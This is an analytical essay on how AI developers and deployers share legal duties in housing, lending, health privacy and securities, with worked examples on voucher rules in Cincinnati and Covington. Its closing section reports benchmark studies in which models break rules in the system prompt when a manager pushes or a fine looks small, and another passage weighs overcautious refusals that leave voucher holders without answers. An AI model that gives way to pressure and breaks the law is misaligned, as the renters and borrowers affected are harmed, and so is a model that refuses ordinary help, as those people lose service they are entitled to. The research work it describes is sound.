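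The new law covers software whose output materially influences a decision about someone's access to housing, loans, health care or certain other services. The developer must tell each deployer the software's purpose, its known limits, the kinds of data used to train it, and how to monitor it and review its output. It must announce important updates, including changes to the model's parameters. The deployer must tell people that it uses the software and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. On request, it must tell them how to correct wrong data and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Both the developer and the deployer must keep records for three years.

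Small deployers aren't exempt. A landlord with six apartments in Denver who uses an assistant to rank applicants will have all the duties of a deployer. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day but cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

The law is less clear about whether the developer of a general-purpose model has any duties. It doesn't cover conversational tools if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies may not meet the second condition, because they allow some housing and credit uses with human review. But the maker of a component isn't a developer under the law if it doesn't actually know that someone has built the component into a decision-making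 product.

When covered software contributes to a decision that breaks Colorado's discrimination laws, the developer and the company using the software share liability according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's own discriminatory acts, with an exception for unintended uses. That rule could limit indemnities like the one in Anthropic's terms.

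The details are unsettled. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January, after drafts in August and October. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June that a court stay on enforcement from a lawsuit by the AI company xAI also covers the new law.

One dispute is over who must prove that software influenced a decision. The October draft presumes influence if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who reaches the same conclusion independently would trigger the presumption.

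Crenshaw is right about the logic. But only the landlord has evidence of how he chose, and the draft lets him rebut the presumption with records from the time. A rejected applicant would find it almost impossible to prove the opposite, so the fourth criterion supports the presumption, although landlords who review applications honestly will have to keep more records.

### How HIPAA passes duties along a chain

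American health privacy law has used contracts to divide duties for more than twenty years. Federal regulations prescribe much of the business associate agreement, the contract between a clinic and an outside company that handles patient information for it. The agreement must set out how the company may use the information and require the company to protect it, report breaches and help the clinic give patients access to their records. When the agreement ends, the company must return or destroy the information if feasible.

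The company must also get the same promises from any subcontractor that handles the information. Suppose a clinic buys a messaging service that sends patients' questions to a model on the developer's servers. The clinic signs an agreement with the messaging company, which signs one with the developer. So the clinic doesn't have to negotiate with a developer thousands of times its size, and the developer doesn't have to deal separately with every clinic.

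At first, these companies had duties mainly through their contracts. If a billing company leaked records, federal regulators could act against the clinic but generally not against the billing company. Congress changed this in 2009, and regulations that took full effect in 2013 made business associates and their subcontractors directly liable for many of the duties.

Signing an agreement doesn't free the clinic from its own duties. If the developer has a breach, it must tell the company it contracted with, and the clinic remains responsible for making sure patients hear about it. Patients therefore don't need to know who the subcontractors are.

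Colorado's new law leaves this arrangement mostly unchanged. It exempts clinics and their business associates from most of its requirements, but still applies to their employment decisions and some disclosures about financial assistance.

### Four duties, divided

The criteria produce a different division for each of these four duties.

| Duty | Developer's part | Deployer's part | Who has the main duty |
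|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for refusing credit | Disclose how far anyone can trust the model's account of its reasons; announce updates | Decide on recorded grounds and send the notice on time | Deployer |
| Avoid steering | Train the model not to choose areas by protected characteristics | Tell the model it is acting for a housing business; restrict its search terms; test its recommendations | Both |
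| Keep patient records confidential | Secure its servers, limit its use of the data and report breaches | Sign the agreement and control which records the assistant can open | Both |
| Register before giving personalised investment advice | Keep the model to general information unless the deployer shows it is registered | Register, or don't offer the advice | Deployer |

A bank that refuses credit has the application, knows its own lending standards and can send the applicant a letter giving its reasons. Proving that those reasons are true is harder, and the official commentary on Regulation B requires a creditor to state the factors it actually considered. If the bank lets a general-purpose model recommend a refusal and then asks it for an explanation, the model will write plausible reasons that may not be what produced the recommendation. Neither the bank nor the model's developer can easily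 check. The simplest solution is for the bank to make the decision with a scoring formula whose factors it can list, and to use the assistant only to explain the result.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would accept an applicant's credit score and length of employment as specific enough reasons, but not a reference to the bank's internal policies. The bank can send one notice for both federal and Colorado law if the notice satisfies both.

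Preventing steering requires both the brokerage and the model's developer. The brokerage can't remove what a rented model has learned about who lives in which part of Seattle, and the developer can't tell whether a question about neighbourhoods comes from a home seeker or a student. The brokerage should therefore state its role in the system prompt, and the developer should train the model to act properly in that role. Colorado's new law won't help much here because it excludes advertising, search and product recommendations from the decisions it covers, though housing law still applies to them.

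For patient records, the developer's work is mostly deciding how long its servers keep messages and which employees can read them, rather than training the model. The hospital's software controls whether the assistant can open another patient's file.

A model can't register as an investment adviser, so that duty has to fall on a business. The developer can check whether the business has registered, because US regulators run free public databases of registered advisers and brokers. Before letting a deployer switch off the default against personal recommendations, the developer could ask for a registration number and look it up. This would take a few minutes per account. Without this check, the model would have to guess in every conversation whether its deployer was registered. Exempt advisers would need another way to show their status.

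Colorado's new chatbot law, which also takes effect on 1 January, prohibits companies from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. That rule limits what a company may claim about its advice but doesn't determine whether the company needs to register.

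### When one company does everything, or nobody can

A developer that runs its own consumer app is also the deployer, so it has both sets of duties. It controls the weights, the system prompt, the stored conversations and the updates. The EU has adapted to this by giving its AI Office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose model and product come from the same company or corporate group. National authorities supervise other deployers.

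The company that stores the Columbus woman's blood test completely controls the file, so under the four criteria it should keep the file confidential. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, doesn't require this because the company isn't acting for a hospital. The least-cost principle supports extending the law to cover this case, and a company could follow the principle voluntarily in the meantime.

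After the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, it can't update the copies, see how people use them or recall them, so it has to do its share before release, through training, testing and documentation. The EU's ban on intimate images takes this into account by making the corrective measures that count as reasonable depend partly on how the provider released the system. Whoever runs the model must then do the updating and monitoring. For small deployers, a hosting company could do this, since it can change a default prompt or close an account as easily as a developer can.

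Under Colorado's law, a landlord who retrains an open-weight model to rank his own applicants is only a deployer, because the law doesn't count a business as a developer if it builds software for internal use and doesn't offer it to others. A company that retrained the model and sold it to landlords for that purpose would be a developer. The original developer wouldn't be responsible for the changed use in either case. This is a fair way to assign blame, but a family the landlord rejects gets no protection from the model while he is using it. A developer that knows people can easily remove its safeguards has a reason to study, before releasing the weights, how long those safeguards last.

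Sometimes the user hides the relevant fact. A rental agent might tell a consumer chatbot that he is a student writing about segregation, ask where Muslims live in Cincinnati, and use the answer to sort his clients. Only he knows that housing law applies, so the duty to follow it has to be his. The developer can't reliably detect the lie in one conversation, though it might notice an account that uploads forty rental applications in a month.

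The developer can also make some lies useless. The model can leave "no children" out of apartment listings for everyone, with almost no loss to honest users, so the agent gains nothing by pretending to be someone else. But refusing every question about segregation would greatly hinder students, journalists and researchers, so the developer should let the model answer and leave the agent to face the consequences if he misuses the answer.

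### Chains of vendors

Many landlords don't buy directly from a developer. A small company might build a tenant-scoring tool on a rented model and sell it to a property management platform, which offers it to landlords. If the tool gives an applicant a risk score of 82 out of 100 and the landlord doubles her deposit, the August draft would require him to tell her the score and explain the personal data behind it, even though he may never have heard of the company that calculated the score.

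The draft deals with this by giving duties to "midstream developers", companies that put another company's decision-making technology into their own product. They must collect the documentation from their suppliers, as far as they reasonably can, and pass it on to their customers. One of the draft's examples is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models.

Businesses object that landlords and banks can't trace the origin of all the personal data they use. The October draft would make a deployer name the specific sources of that data, and would presume that the deployer knows where its vendors got it. If a consumer asks for data that the deployer doesn't hold, the deployer would have 15 days to list every third party that does. Crenshaw argues that this is unworkable for companies with many vendors. The Chamber wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources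 and to identify only the company that supplied the data directly.

HIPAA offers a reasonable compromise, because each company in the chain deals mainly with its direct suppliers and customers. A landlord could name his direct supplier, and the supplier could be required to answer the applicant or pass her request to its own supplier. This would suit the landlord with six apartments, who can't bargain with a large platform for better information. The presumption that a buyer knows its vendors' sources makes more sense for a large bank, which can refuse to buy a product until the vendor identifies them.

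### Shared blame and paper compliance

Critics argue that dividing duties gives each company someone else to blame. When a family complains about a rejection, the landlord can say the model produced the ranking, and the developer can say the landlord wrote a bad prompt. The family has seen neither the prompt nor the test results. Colorado's relative-fault rule could make this worse, because each company saves money by proving that the other was more careless.

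The usual reply is that a law can divide duties without making the victim work out who was at fault. Under joint liability, the family could collect the full amount from either company and leave the two to settle their shares. Colorado's new law doesn't create that right, though it preserves any that already exists. Another option is HIPAA's approach to breaches, under which patients can turn to the clinic whichever supplier caused the problem. In housing, the landlord would answer to the family first and could then claim the developer's share from the developer. But a small landlord might be unable to pay, so the family would still need a way to claim against the developer directly.

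A more serious objection is that companies may document discrimination instead of preventing it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new Colorado law removes the 2024 act's affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its tool ranks families with children below similar couples without children. The developer could meet the documentation requirement by listing this as a known limitation. Even if the landlord sent every rejected family a correct notice, the tool could go on ranking families with children lower.

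Defenders of the new act can point out that this landlord would still be breaking discrimination law. Complying with the act is no defence, and the developer can be liable too if the landlord used the tool as intended. The documents would also help the family, because neither company could claim that it didn't know. This reply works well for housing, where older laws already prohibit the result. It is weaker for federal lending law. The CFPB no longer recognises disparate-impact claims under ECOA, so a neutral rule that excludes a protected group may be fully documented and break no other law.

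Legislators could also judge the safeguards by their results. Under the EU's ban on intimate images, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A similar rule for tenant-scoring tools would require developers to reduce the difference in rankings before selling a tool, and landlords to stop using it if the difference reappeared among their own applicants.

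## Which law applies, and what to do when laws conflict

Even if a developer and a landlord divide their duties sensibly, they can still apply the wrong city's law. Sometimes the assistant can't tell which law applies because it lacks a fact, such as where the apartment is, which the user may be able to supply if asked. Sometimes two laws apply and one is stricter, so the assistant can satisfy both by following the stricter one. Real contradictions, where obeying one law means breaking another, are much rarer, and asking the user can't resolve them.

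Federal statutes in these sectors leave little room for conflict with state law, because most of them let states add protection. The Fair Housing Act overrides a state law only if that law requires or permits discrimination that the Act forbids. ECOA, the federal law against credit discrimination, preserves consistent state laws, and the CFPB may not find a state law inconsistent if it gives applicants greater protection. HIPAA's rules override a state law if a clinic can't comply with both, but a stricter state privacy law generally still applies.

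Laws are more likely to contradict each other between countries. An SEC rule requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. Suppose a customer in Leipzig asks a New York broker to erase her month-old conversation with its assistant. The GDPR lets companies keep data that the law requires them to keep, but only if that law is an EU or member-state law. The broker may have another ground for refusing, such as the need to defend itself against legal claims. Otherwise it has to break one of the two laws. Its lawyers should decide how to handle such requests before it opens in Germany, and the assistant should pass on her request without promising a result.

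### The place that counts

| Sector | Place that usually decides | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Where the dwelling is | City limits don't follow postal addresses |
| Lending | Where the borrower lives; for a mortgage, also where the property is | The bank's home state can govern the interest rate |
| Health information | Where the provider operates, where the patient is, or both | Patients travel, and some laws follow residents |
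| Securities | Where the investor is and where the firm has its office | Small numbers of clients may not trigger registration |

A single location setting isn't enough to determine which laws apply. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that a national bank may charge borrowers in other states the interest its home state allows. In 2009 it held that states can enforce their own fair lending laws against national banks in court. If a borrower asks a bank's assistant why her rate is so high and whether the bank discriminated against her, the two answers may depend on different states' laws.

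If the woman in Columbus who uploaded a blood test to a consumer chatbot lived in Seattle, Washington's My Health My Data Act would give her more rights over the file. The act protects Washington residents and people whose health data a company collects in the state. Under securities law, an investment adviser generally doesn't have to register in a state where it has no office and has had fewer than six clients in the past year. A customer couldn't tell the assistant how many clients the firm has in her state.

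An internet address is a poor substitute for these facts. It shows roughly where a connection joins the public internet, which may be an employer's network, a mobile carrier's gateway in another city or a privacy service abroad. It often identifies the right country but is much less reliable for cities, and it couldn't dependably distinguish Cincinnati from Covington, Kentucky, across the Ohio River. Even an accurate reading would give the renter's location, but housing law depends on the apartment's. And if the landlord's software forwards her message to the developer, the developer normally sees the address of the landlord's server.

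### A landlord who refuses vouchers

A housing voucher is a federal subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to a private landlord. Suppose a property manager has buildings in Cincinnati and Covington, and uses the system prompt to tell its assistant to reject anyone who wants to pay with a voucher.

The Fair Housing Act does not make it illegal to refuse vouchers as such. However, owners of some subsidised buildings, including those financed with the federal low-income housing tax credit, may not turn a tenant away because she has a voucher. Ohio adds to the federal list of protected characteristics, but it does not add source of income. Under federal and state law alone, the instruction therefore looks lawful for an ordinary apartment in Cincinnati.

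Griffin's *Fair Housing 101*, a set of training slides from a local civil rights group, lists source of income among the characteristics Cincinnati protected in 2024, along with age, marital status, sexual orientation, natural hairstyles associated with race, and Appalachian origin. If the city's source-of-income rule covers vouchers and is still in force, the property manager can't apply its policy there.

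Laws against discrimination based on a tenant's source of income don't always cover housing vouchers. In 2010, a Minnesota appeals court held that the state's protection for people on public assistance didn't require landlords to accept vouchers. The assistant therefore needs the current text of the city code, including its definitions.

A summary of the law could easily mislead the assistant. *2026 Fair Housing Training* (Willis, 2026), a lawyer's course for landlords on both sides of the river, omits source of income from its list of Cincinnati's protected characteristics. If the landlord's software retrieved those slides, the assistant would probably approve the voucher policy. The course also states that HUD rescinded its disparate-impact regulations in January 2026, but a few slides later it correctly states that HUD was proposing to remove them. The assistant may retrieve only the slide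 with the mistake and miss the correction.

Willis also describes an Ohio statute that bars local governments from regulating rights and obligations already covered by the state's landlord and tenant law. A landlord might argue that the statute invalidates the city's voucher rule. The assistant shouldn't accept that argument on the landlord's behalf, since he can ask a court to decide it.

Across the river, Willis's list for Kentucky matches the seven federal characteristics. For Covington, it adds ancestry, place of birth, sexual orientation, gender identity, and marital or parental status. House Bill 18, enacted in 2024 over the governor's veto, bars Kentucky's local governments from making landlords accept vouchers, so the property manager may refuse them for an ordinary Covington apartment. Each city's list includes something the other's lacks, so following Cincinnati's rules everywhere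 would still miss place of birth.

Even in Covington, a landlord who refuses vouchers could face a disparate-impact claim. According to Willis, about 90 percent of voucher holders in Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, are Black, so a refusal that looks neutral could exclude many more Black renters than white ones. In 2007, the federal appeals court for Ohio and Kentucky heard a case about a Louisville landlord who had stopped taking vouchers. It held that such a policy could in principle support a disparate-impact claim, but ruled for the landlord because the statistics weren't good enough. An assistant can follow the policy in Covington, but shouldn't assure the landlord that nobody could challenge it.

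When a woman with a voucher asks about a particular apartment, the software should look up the building's municipality, not the city in its postal address. Norwood, for instance, is a separate city surrounded by Cincinnati, and mail there often carries a Cincinnati address. The software should also check whether the building has a tax credit or another subsidy. If the apartment is in Cincinnati, the assistant should offer her a viewing on the same terms as anyone else and alert the manager to the problem with the instruction. For the Covington apartment, it should tell her at once that the landlord doesn't accept vouchers, before she pays an application fee. It shouldn't tell her she is "unqualified" or that the law requires the refusal.

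Some local rules depend on facts about the landlord as well as the place. According to Willis, Cincinnati requires landlords who control more than 25 rental units and require deposits to offer an alternative, such as six monthly instalments or a deposit of no more than half a month's rent. The landlord with six apartments wouldn't have to offer this. His assistant can't tell from the property's location how many units he controls, but he can enter the number once when he sets it up.

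### When asking costs less than guessing

Now suppose the woman writes to the property manager's general inbox and asks only whether the manager takes vouchers. The assistant could answer for Cincinnati, answer for Covington, or ask which apartment she means.

These numbers are invented, but they show how to compare the choices. Suppose wrongly rejecting a voucher holder in Cincinnati has a 5 percent chance of leading to a complaint that costs $40,000, for an expected cost of $2,000. Wrongly telling her that the Covington building takes vouchers costs $50 in a wasted viewing and staff time. If 2 percent of renters leave when the assistant asks a question, and an enquiry is worth $500, asking costs $10 on average.

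Let *p* be the probability that she means Cincinnati. On average, rejecting her costs 2,000*p* dollars and accepting the voucher costs 50(1 − *p*) dollars. The assistant should ask her if both amounts are more than $10.

| Chance that she means Cincinnati | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4 | $49.90 | $10 | Reject |
| 20% | $400 | $40 | $10 | Ask |
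| 70% | $1,400 | $15 | $10 | Ask |
| 95% | $1,900 | $2.50 | $10 | Accept |

With these costs, asking is cheapest when the chance is between 0.5 and 80 percent. The range is wide because one mistake costs forty times as much as the other. At 70 percent, for example, the better guess costs $5 more on average than asking.

The calculation counts only the landlord's costs. If few rejected renters complain, a wrongful rejection might cost him $200 on average, and asking would become worthwhile only above 5 percent. But the renter loses just as much whether or not she complains. A developer or regulator should count her loss too, which would lower the threshold again.

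The assistant should ask for as little information as possible. Asking "Which apartment do you mean?" gets the landlord what he needs without collecting the woman's home address, whereas a mortgage lender needs to know which state the property is in. The assistant shouldn't ask at all if the answer wouldn't change what it does next.

### Federal and state officials disagree

Knowing an address helps a bank's assistant less when federal and state officials disagree about the law there. The dispute grew out of President Trump's April 2025 executive order telling federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, according to HUD's August notice. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule at the health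 department, so the shift also affects hospitals that receive federal funds.

In lending, the new Regulation B excludes discrimination claims based on effects alone, and two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and other plaintiffs filed the first on 27 May. In the complaint, NFHA (2026) argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. Some plaintiffs are companies that help lenders find bias in AI credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the judge's timetable for written arguments runs into December (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

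The second suit also challenges the narrower ban on discouraging applicants. Rouzer explains that the old ban had stopped lenders from choosing to keep branches or marketing out of Black communities.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. But a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith isn't liable under ECOA for doing so, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This protection doesn't extend to state law.

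The states have responded unevenly. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which fourteen state attorneys general issued in September, argues that the president and federal agencies can't rewrite federal statutes or change state law by issuing rules. It also describes disparate-impact liability as a constitutional way to uncover hidden or unintended barriers. The attorneys general are plainly right that amending a federal regulation doesn't change state statutes. Their argument does less to settle what ECOA itself means, because courts are now deciding that question.

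The guidance creates no rights or obligations beyond existing law, and whether a state signed it doesn't show what that state's law is. New Jersey didn't sign, yet AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, names New Jersey and Illinois as states that have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability. A similar effort has stalled in Delaware, which did sign. Neither Ohio nor Kentucky signed, but an assistant would be guessing if it took that to mean their laws allow unjustified disparate impacts.

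The federal government has also put pressure on state enforcement. In September 2025, HUD issued guidance that threatened the federal certification of state and local fair housing agencies, and a group of states sued in March 2026, according to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's fair housing policy* (2026). The states said HUD was trying to cut off funding for enforcing protections such as those for sexual orientation. Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes* reported that they later agreed to drop the case. Arizona's attorney general announced a "full victory" in what appears to be the same suit, so the states may have dropped it because they got what they wanted.

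### Programmes for disadvantaged borrowers

Special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups that have had trouble getting credit, come closer to a real contradiction. Wells Fargo's programme began in April 2022 and offered Black and Hispanic borrowers grants, counselling and help with refinancing. The CFPB's new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in such programmes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. On 25 August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged such programmes. They argue in the Federal Register's *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) that the old interpretations can't be reconciled with statutes that forbid discrimination against individuals.

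HUD is now investigating Wells Fargo. On 18 November, nineteen attorneys general wrote to the bank to defend its programme, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Defends Wells Fargo’s Black, Hispanic Homeownership Programs* (2026). They point out that in 1976 Congress specifically authorised for-profit lenders to run such programmes, and argue that no agency can declare them unlawful on its own. This is a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against the agencies' claim that particular programmes need tighter conditions, because Congress also gave regulators the power to write the standards for them.

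A lender can usually satisfy both sides by closing a voluntary programme and helping all first-time buyers instead, though it then loses a way of reaching people it has served badly. But the attorneys general add that state or federal law may sometimes require such a programme to repair past discrimination. If a state court ordered a for-profit bank to offer loans by race while Regulation B forbade it, the bank could not obey both.

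HUD's objection that disparate-impact law leads to racial balancing describes a similar contradiction, but only some ways of reducing a disparity create it. Suppose a bank's $100,000 minimum for home loans excludes many Black applicants because they tend to buy cheaper homes. Lowering the minimum to $50,000 for everyone would reduce the disparity without using anyone's race in a lending decision. Lowering it only for Black applicants would be disparate treatment. An assistant that helps bank staff revise a policy should distinguish between these two changes.

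### Attempts to override state AI laws

A separate federal campaign targets state AI laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposal that would have held back state AI regulation for years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced.

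An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and a court can block one that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Until either happens, a deployer should prepare for Colorado's new law to apply on 1 January 2027, while watching the court case that has put its enforcement on hold.

Most of the rules in these four sectors aren't AI laws. Cincinnati's voucher protection applies to landlords whether they answer the phone themselves or use an assistant. If Colorado's AI law were no longer in force, the Cincinnati assistant would still have to follow the city's rule, unless Congress had passed an exceptionally broad override.

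### What a lender's assistant can safely say

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant whether the bank may use a rule that unintentionally rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. A flat yes or no would be wrong. The assistant can say that intentional racial discrimination in lending is illegal throughout the United States. It can add that the federal credit regulation has excluded claims based on effects alone since 21 July 2026, but that lawsuits challenge this change and housing law or state law may still allow a claim. The assistant should date its answer and tell her where to complain, and it should never tell her that she has no case.

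The assistant can give a more useful answer if it knows where she lives. If she lives in Massachusetts, it can tell her that the state's attorney general considers disparate-impact protections enforceable. It should present this as the attorney general's view, separate from what the statute says and what a court has decided, because many wrong answers about unsettled law come from mixing these up.

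Another customer might ask whether the bank has a grant for Black homebuyers. The assistant should answer from a dated list of programmes that the bank's lawyers maintain, mention those open to everyone and invite the customer to apply for an ordinary mortgage. It shouldn't infer anyone's race from a name. It also shouldn't say that all such grants are illegal, because the new ban on using race applies only to for-profit lenders.

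If a loan officer asks whether the bank can stop testing its policies for disparate impact, the assistant can list the laws that still create a risk and the states where the bank lends, but the bank's lawyers should make the decision. In the meantime, the assistant can keep following the older, broader ban on discouraging people from applying, because there is no downside to avoiding statements such as telling a customer that people from her neighbourhood rarely qualify.

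### Four policies

Someone still has to decide what the assistant does by default when laws differ. One option is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The property manager's assistant would welcome vouchers in Covington as well as Cincinnati, and the developer could train the model to do this without a database of local law. This default would work even when a landlord is careless or a renter never mentions a city, and it would be comparatively easy to test.

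Meta's limits on advertising are the best precedent for using one set of restrictions in several countries. In March 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others. It stopped American advertisers of homes, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, sex or postcode, and required ads aimed at a location to cover a radius of at least 15 miles. Meta later extended similar limits to Canada and parts of Europe, whose discrimination laws differ from American law and from each other. It evidently found one set of restrictions easier to run than a separate set for each country, although it did not apply them worldwide.

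The precedent also shows the drawbacks of a uniform rule. American law allows some housing communities to admit only older residents, but their owners lost the ability to aim ads at older people. A landlord with one vacant apartment can't limit his ad to the surrounding streets. These restrictions do fairly little harm, because the ads still reach the intended audience along with other people. A strict rule would do more harm if applied to an assistant that answers questions, because it could stop the assistant from giving true and lawful information.

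Limiting advertisers' choices also didn't guarantee fair results. Meta's software still decided which eligible people saw each ad, and in 2022 the Justice Department sued over how it chose them. Meta settled by agreeing to build a system that would make the mix of sexes and estimated races among people who saw a housing ad closer to that of the group the advertiser had chosen. An assistant could similarly obey a ban on mentioning religion and still recommend areas by religion. Government support for a uniform rule can also weaken. Willis lists HUD's guidance on applying the Fair Housing Act to digital advertising among the documents HUD removed in September 2025.

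There may also be no strictest rule to follow. The choice is easy for housing vouchers, because requiring landlords to accept them is stricter than letting landlords refuse. But on special purpose credit programmes, federal officials want the bank to ignore race, while some state officials may want it to repair racial harm, so neither position is stricter than the other.

Following the law of the relevant place avoids these problems when the place is known and the law is clear. It respects the different choices that voters in Ohio and Kentucky, or at least their governments, have made, and it gives each renter all the protection she is entitled to. But the deployer has to buy or maintain accurate rules for every city it serves, and the disagreement over Cincinnati shows how easily a plausible source can be wrong.

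A developer could instead set a fixed minimum and let deployers choose stricter rules. The model would always refuse to reject people by race or to write "no children" in an ordinary apartment listing, but each landlord would decide about vouchers. This suits unsettled law, because a bank can choose how much legal risk to take on disparate impact without asking the developer to take a side. But a Cincinnati landlord could choose to reject vouchers, through ignorance of the law or on purpose, and the model would help him. The results also depend on what the minimum includes. Including disparate impact would impose the view of fourteen attorneys general on the whole country, while leaving it out would put the developer much closer to the CFPB's view.

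The most cautious policy is for the assistant to decline to answer and explain why. This works best when a wrong answer would be hard to undo and a qualified person is available soon, as when a bank must decide whether to continue a race-based grant. For everyday questions, declining can do more harm than a wrong answer. A woman whose housing voucher expires on Friday needs to know today which apartments she can apply for, and refusing to tell her may itself be unlawful. If the assistant cites legal uncertainty only to voucher holders, it also gives them worse service than everyone else.

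Explanations can also overstate the law. Willis teaches leasing staff that, if asked whether many families live in a building, they should say that company policy and fair housing law don't permit them to answer. The company can adopt that policy, and the script is safe for employees to use, but it is less clear that the law forbids every truthful answer. An assistant that repeated the script would give thousands of renters doubtful legal information.

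For most deployers, the default should be the law of the relevant place, plus a minimum standard that no landlord or bank can switch off. The strict rule makes sense where it barely burdens honest users, as with discriminatory phrases in listings, or where nobody can tell which place is involved. An assistant should abstain only on the disputed legal point. A bank's assistant can decline to predict how the lawsuits will end and still take the customer's application, and the Cincinnati assistant can book the viewing while leaving the validity of the city's ordinance to a court.

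## Do models obey a sector rule once they have it?

A model can still turn a voucher holder away after the landlord's software has found the right municipality and put Cincinnati's voucher rule in the system prompt. In experiments since 2025, how often models broke rules like this one ranged from never to almost always, depending on the model, the wording of the rule and who was asking.

A model can break a rule because it has no information about it, as when a city passes the rule after training ends. It can also have the rule but fail to recognize that it applies. For example, a model that defines steering perfectly may still choose areas by religion when a user mentions her mosque. Or it can recognize that the rule applies and break it anyway because a manager or customer wants something else. Each failure needs a different fix. A legal database can supply missing rules, but it won't stop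 a model from breaking a rule to satisfy a leasing manager.

Experimenters can separate the three failures by changing one thing at a time. If compliance rises when they supply the rule, the model lacked it. If compliance falls when they keep the rule and add a demanding boss, the model yielded to pressure. Failure to see that a rule applies is the hardest to isolate. Experimenters usually have to infer it when the model has the rule and is under no pressure but still answers wrong.

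### Ordinary requests under European law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on office tasks that an agent could complete either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. No user in the test asks for anything illegal. In a hypothetical example, a manager asks an agent to email every customer about a sale, using a tool with a setting that excludes people who never agreed to marketing. Sending the email is legal only if the agent turns that setting on.

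The researchers wrote 60 such requests and reworded them to make 600, across six areas including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. A program then compared the settings in each tool call with a list of unlawful values, each with a citation to the legislation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting lawfully 55.3 percent of the time, followed by GPT-4.1 at 49.5 percent. Qwen3 14B came last at 38.1 percent. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the smallest of the three Qwen models beat the other two.

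Lichkovski and colleagues then put the relevant articles of EU law into Gemini 2.5 Flash's system prompt and told it to comply, but its score barely changed. If the model had failed mainly because it didn't know the law, adding the articles should have helped. The requests also put little pressure on the model, so the most likely explanation is that it didn't connect an article of data protection law with a setting in an office tool. The test can't confirm this because it scores only the tool calls.

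This result deserves less weight than it sometimes gets, because it comes from one model, now well out of date, and has a wide margin of error. The researchers also excluded every trial in which the model didn't call the necessary tool, which left only about 30 percent of trials in the worst category. That rule would have excluded an agent that stopped to ask whether the customers had agreed to marketing, as a careful employee might.

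### When the lawful choice costs more

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) tested pressure in much more detail. Twelve models each played "Penny", a purchasing assistant in a company's Slack workspace, and had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The system prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. Only two of the five suppliers held the environmental certificate. The cheaper of those two charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver than the cheapest supplier without a certificate, which charged $2,800.

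The researchers varied the wording of the rule, from a command that the company use certified suppliers, to a neutral report that the state had enacted a regulation, to a statement that certification wasn't mandatory. They also varied the information about fines in the prompt. The results for five of the twelve models show the range.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small and unlikely fine | Neutral report, no fine mentioned |
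|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

The percentages show how often each model recommended a certified supplier. With a plain command and no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. So these models can follow a simple rule in a system prompt, even when doing so nearly doubles the price.

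Mentioning a small fine made several models less obedient. The prompt described an audit as "unlikely but possible" and set the fine at $2,400. The researchers read "unlikely" as a one in five chance, which makes the expected fine $480, while complying costs $2,400 more than buying from the cheapest supplier. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent with the small fine, but was back at 100 percent when the fine was large and likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

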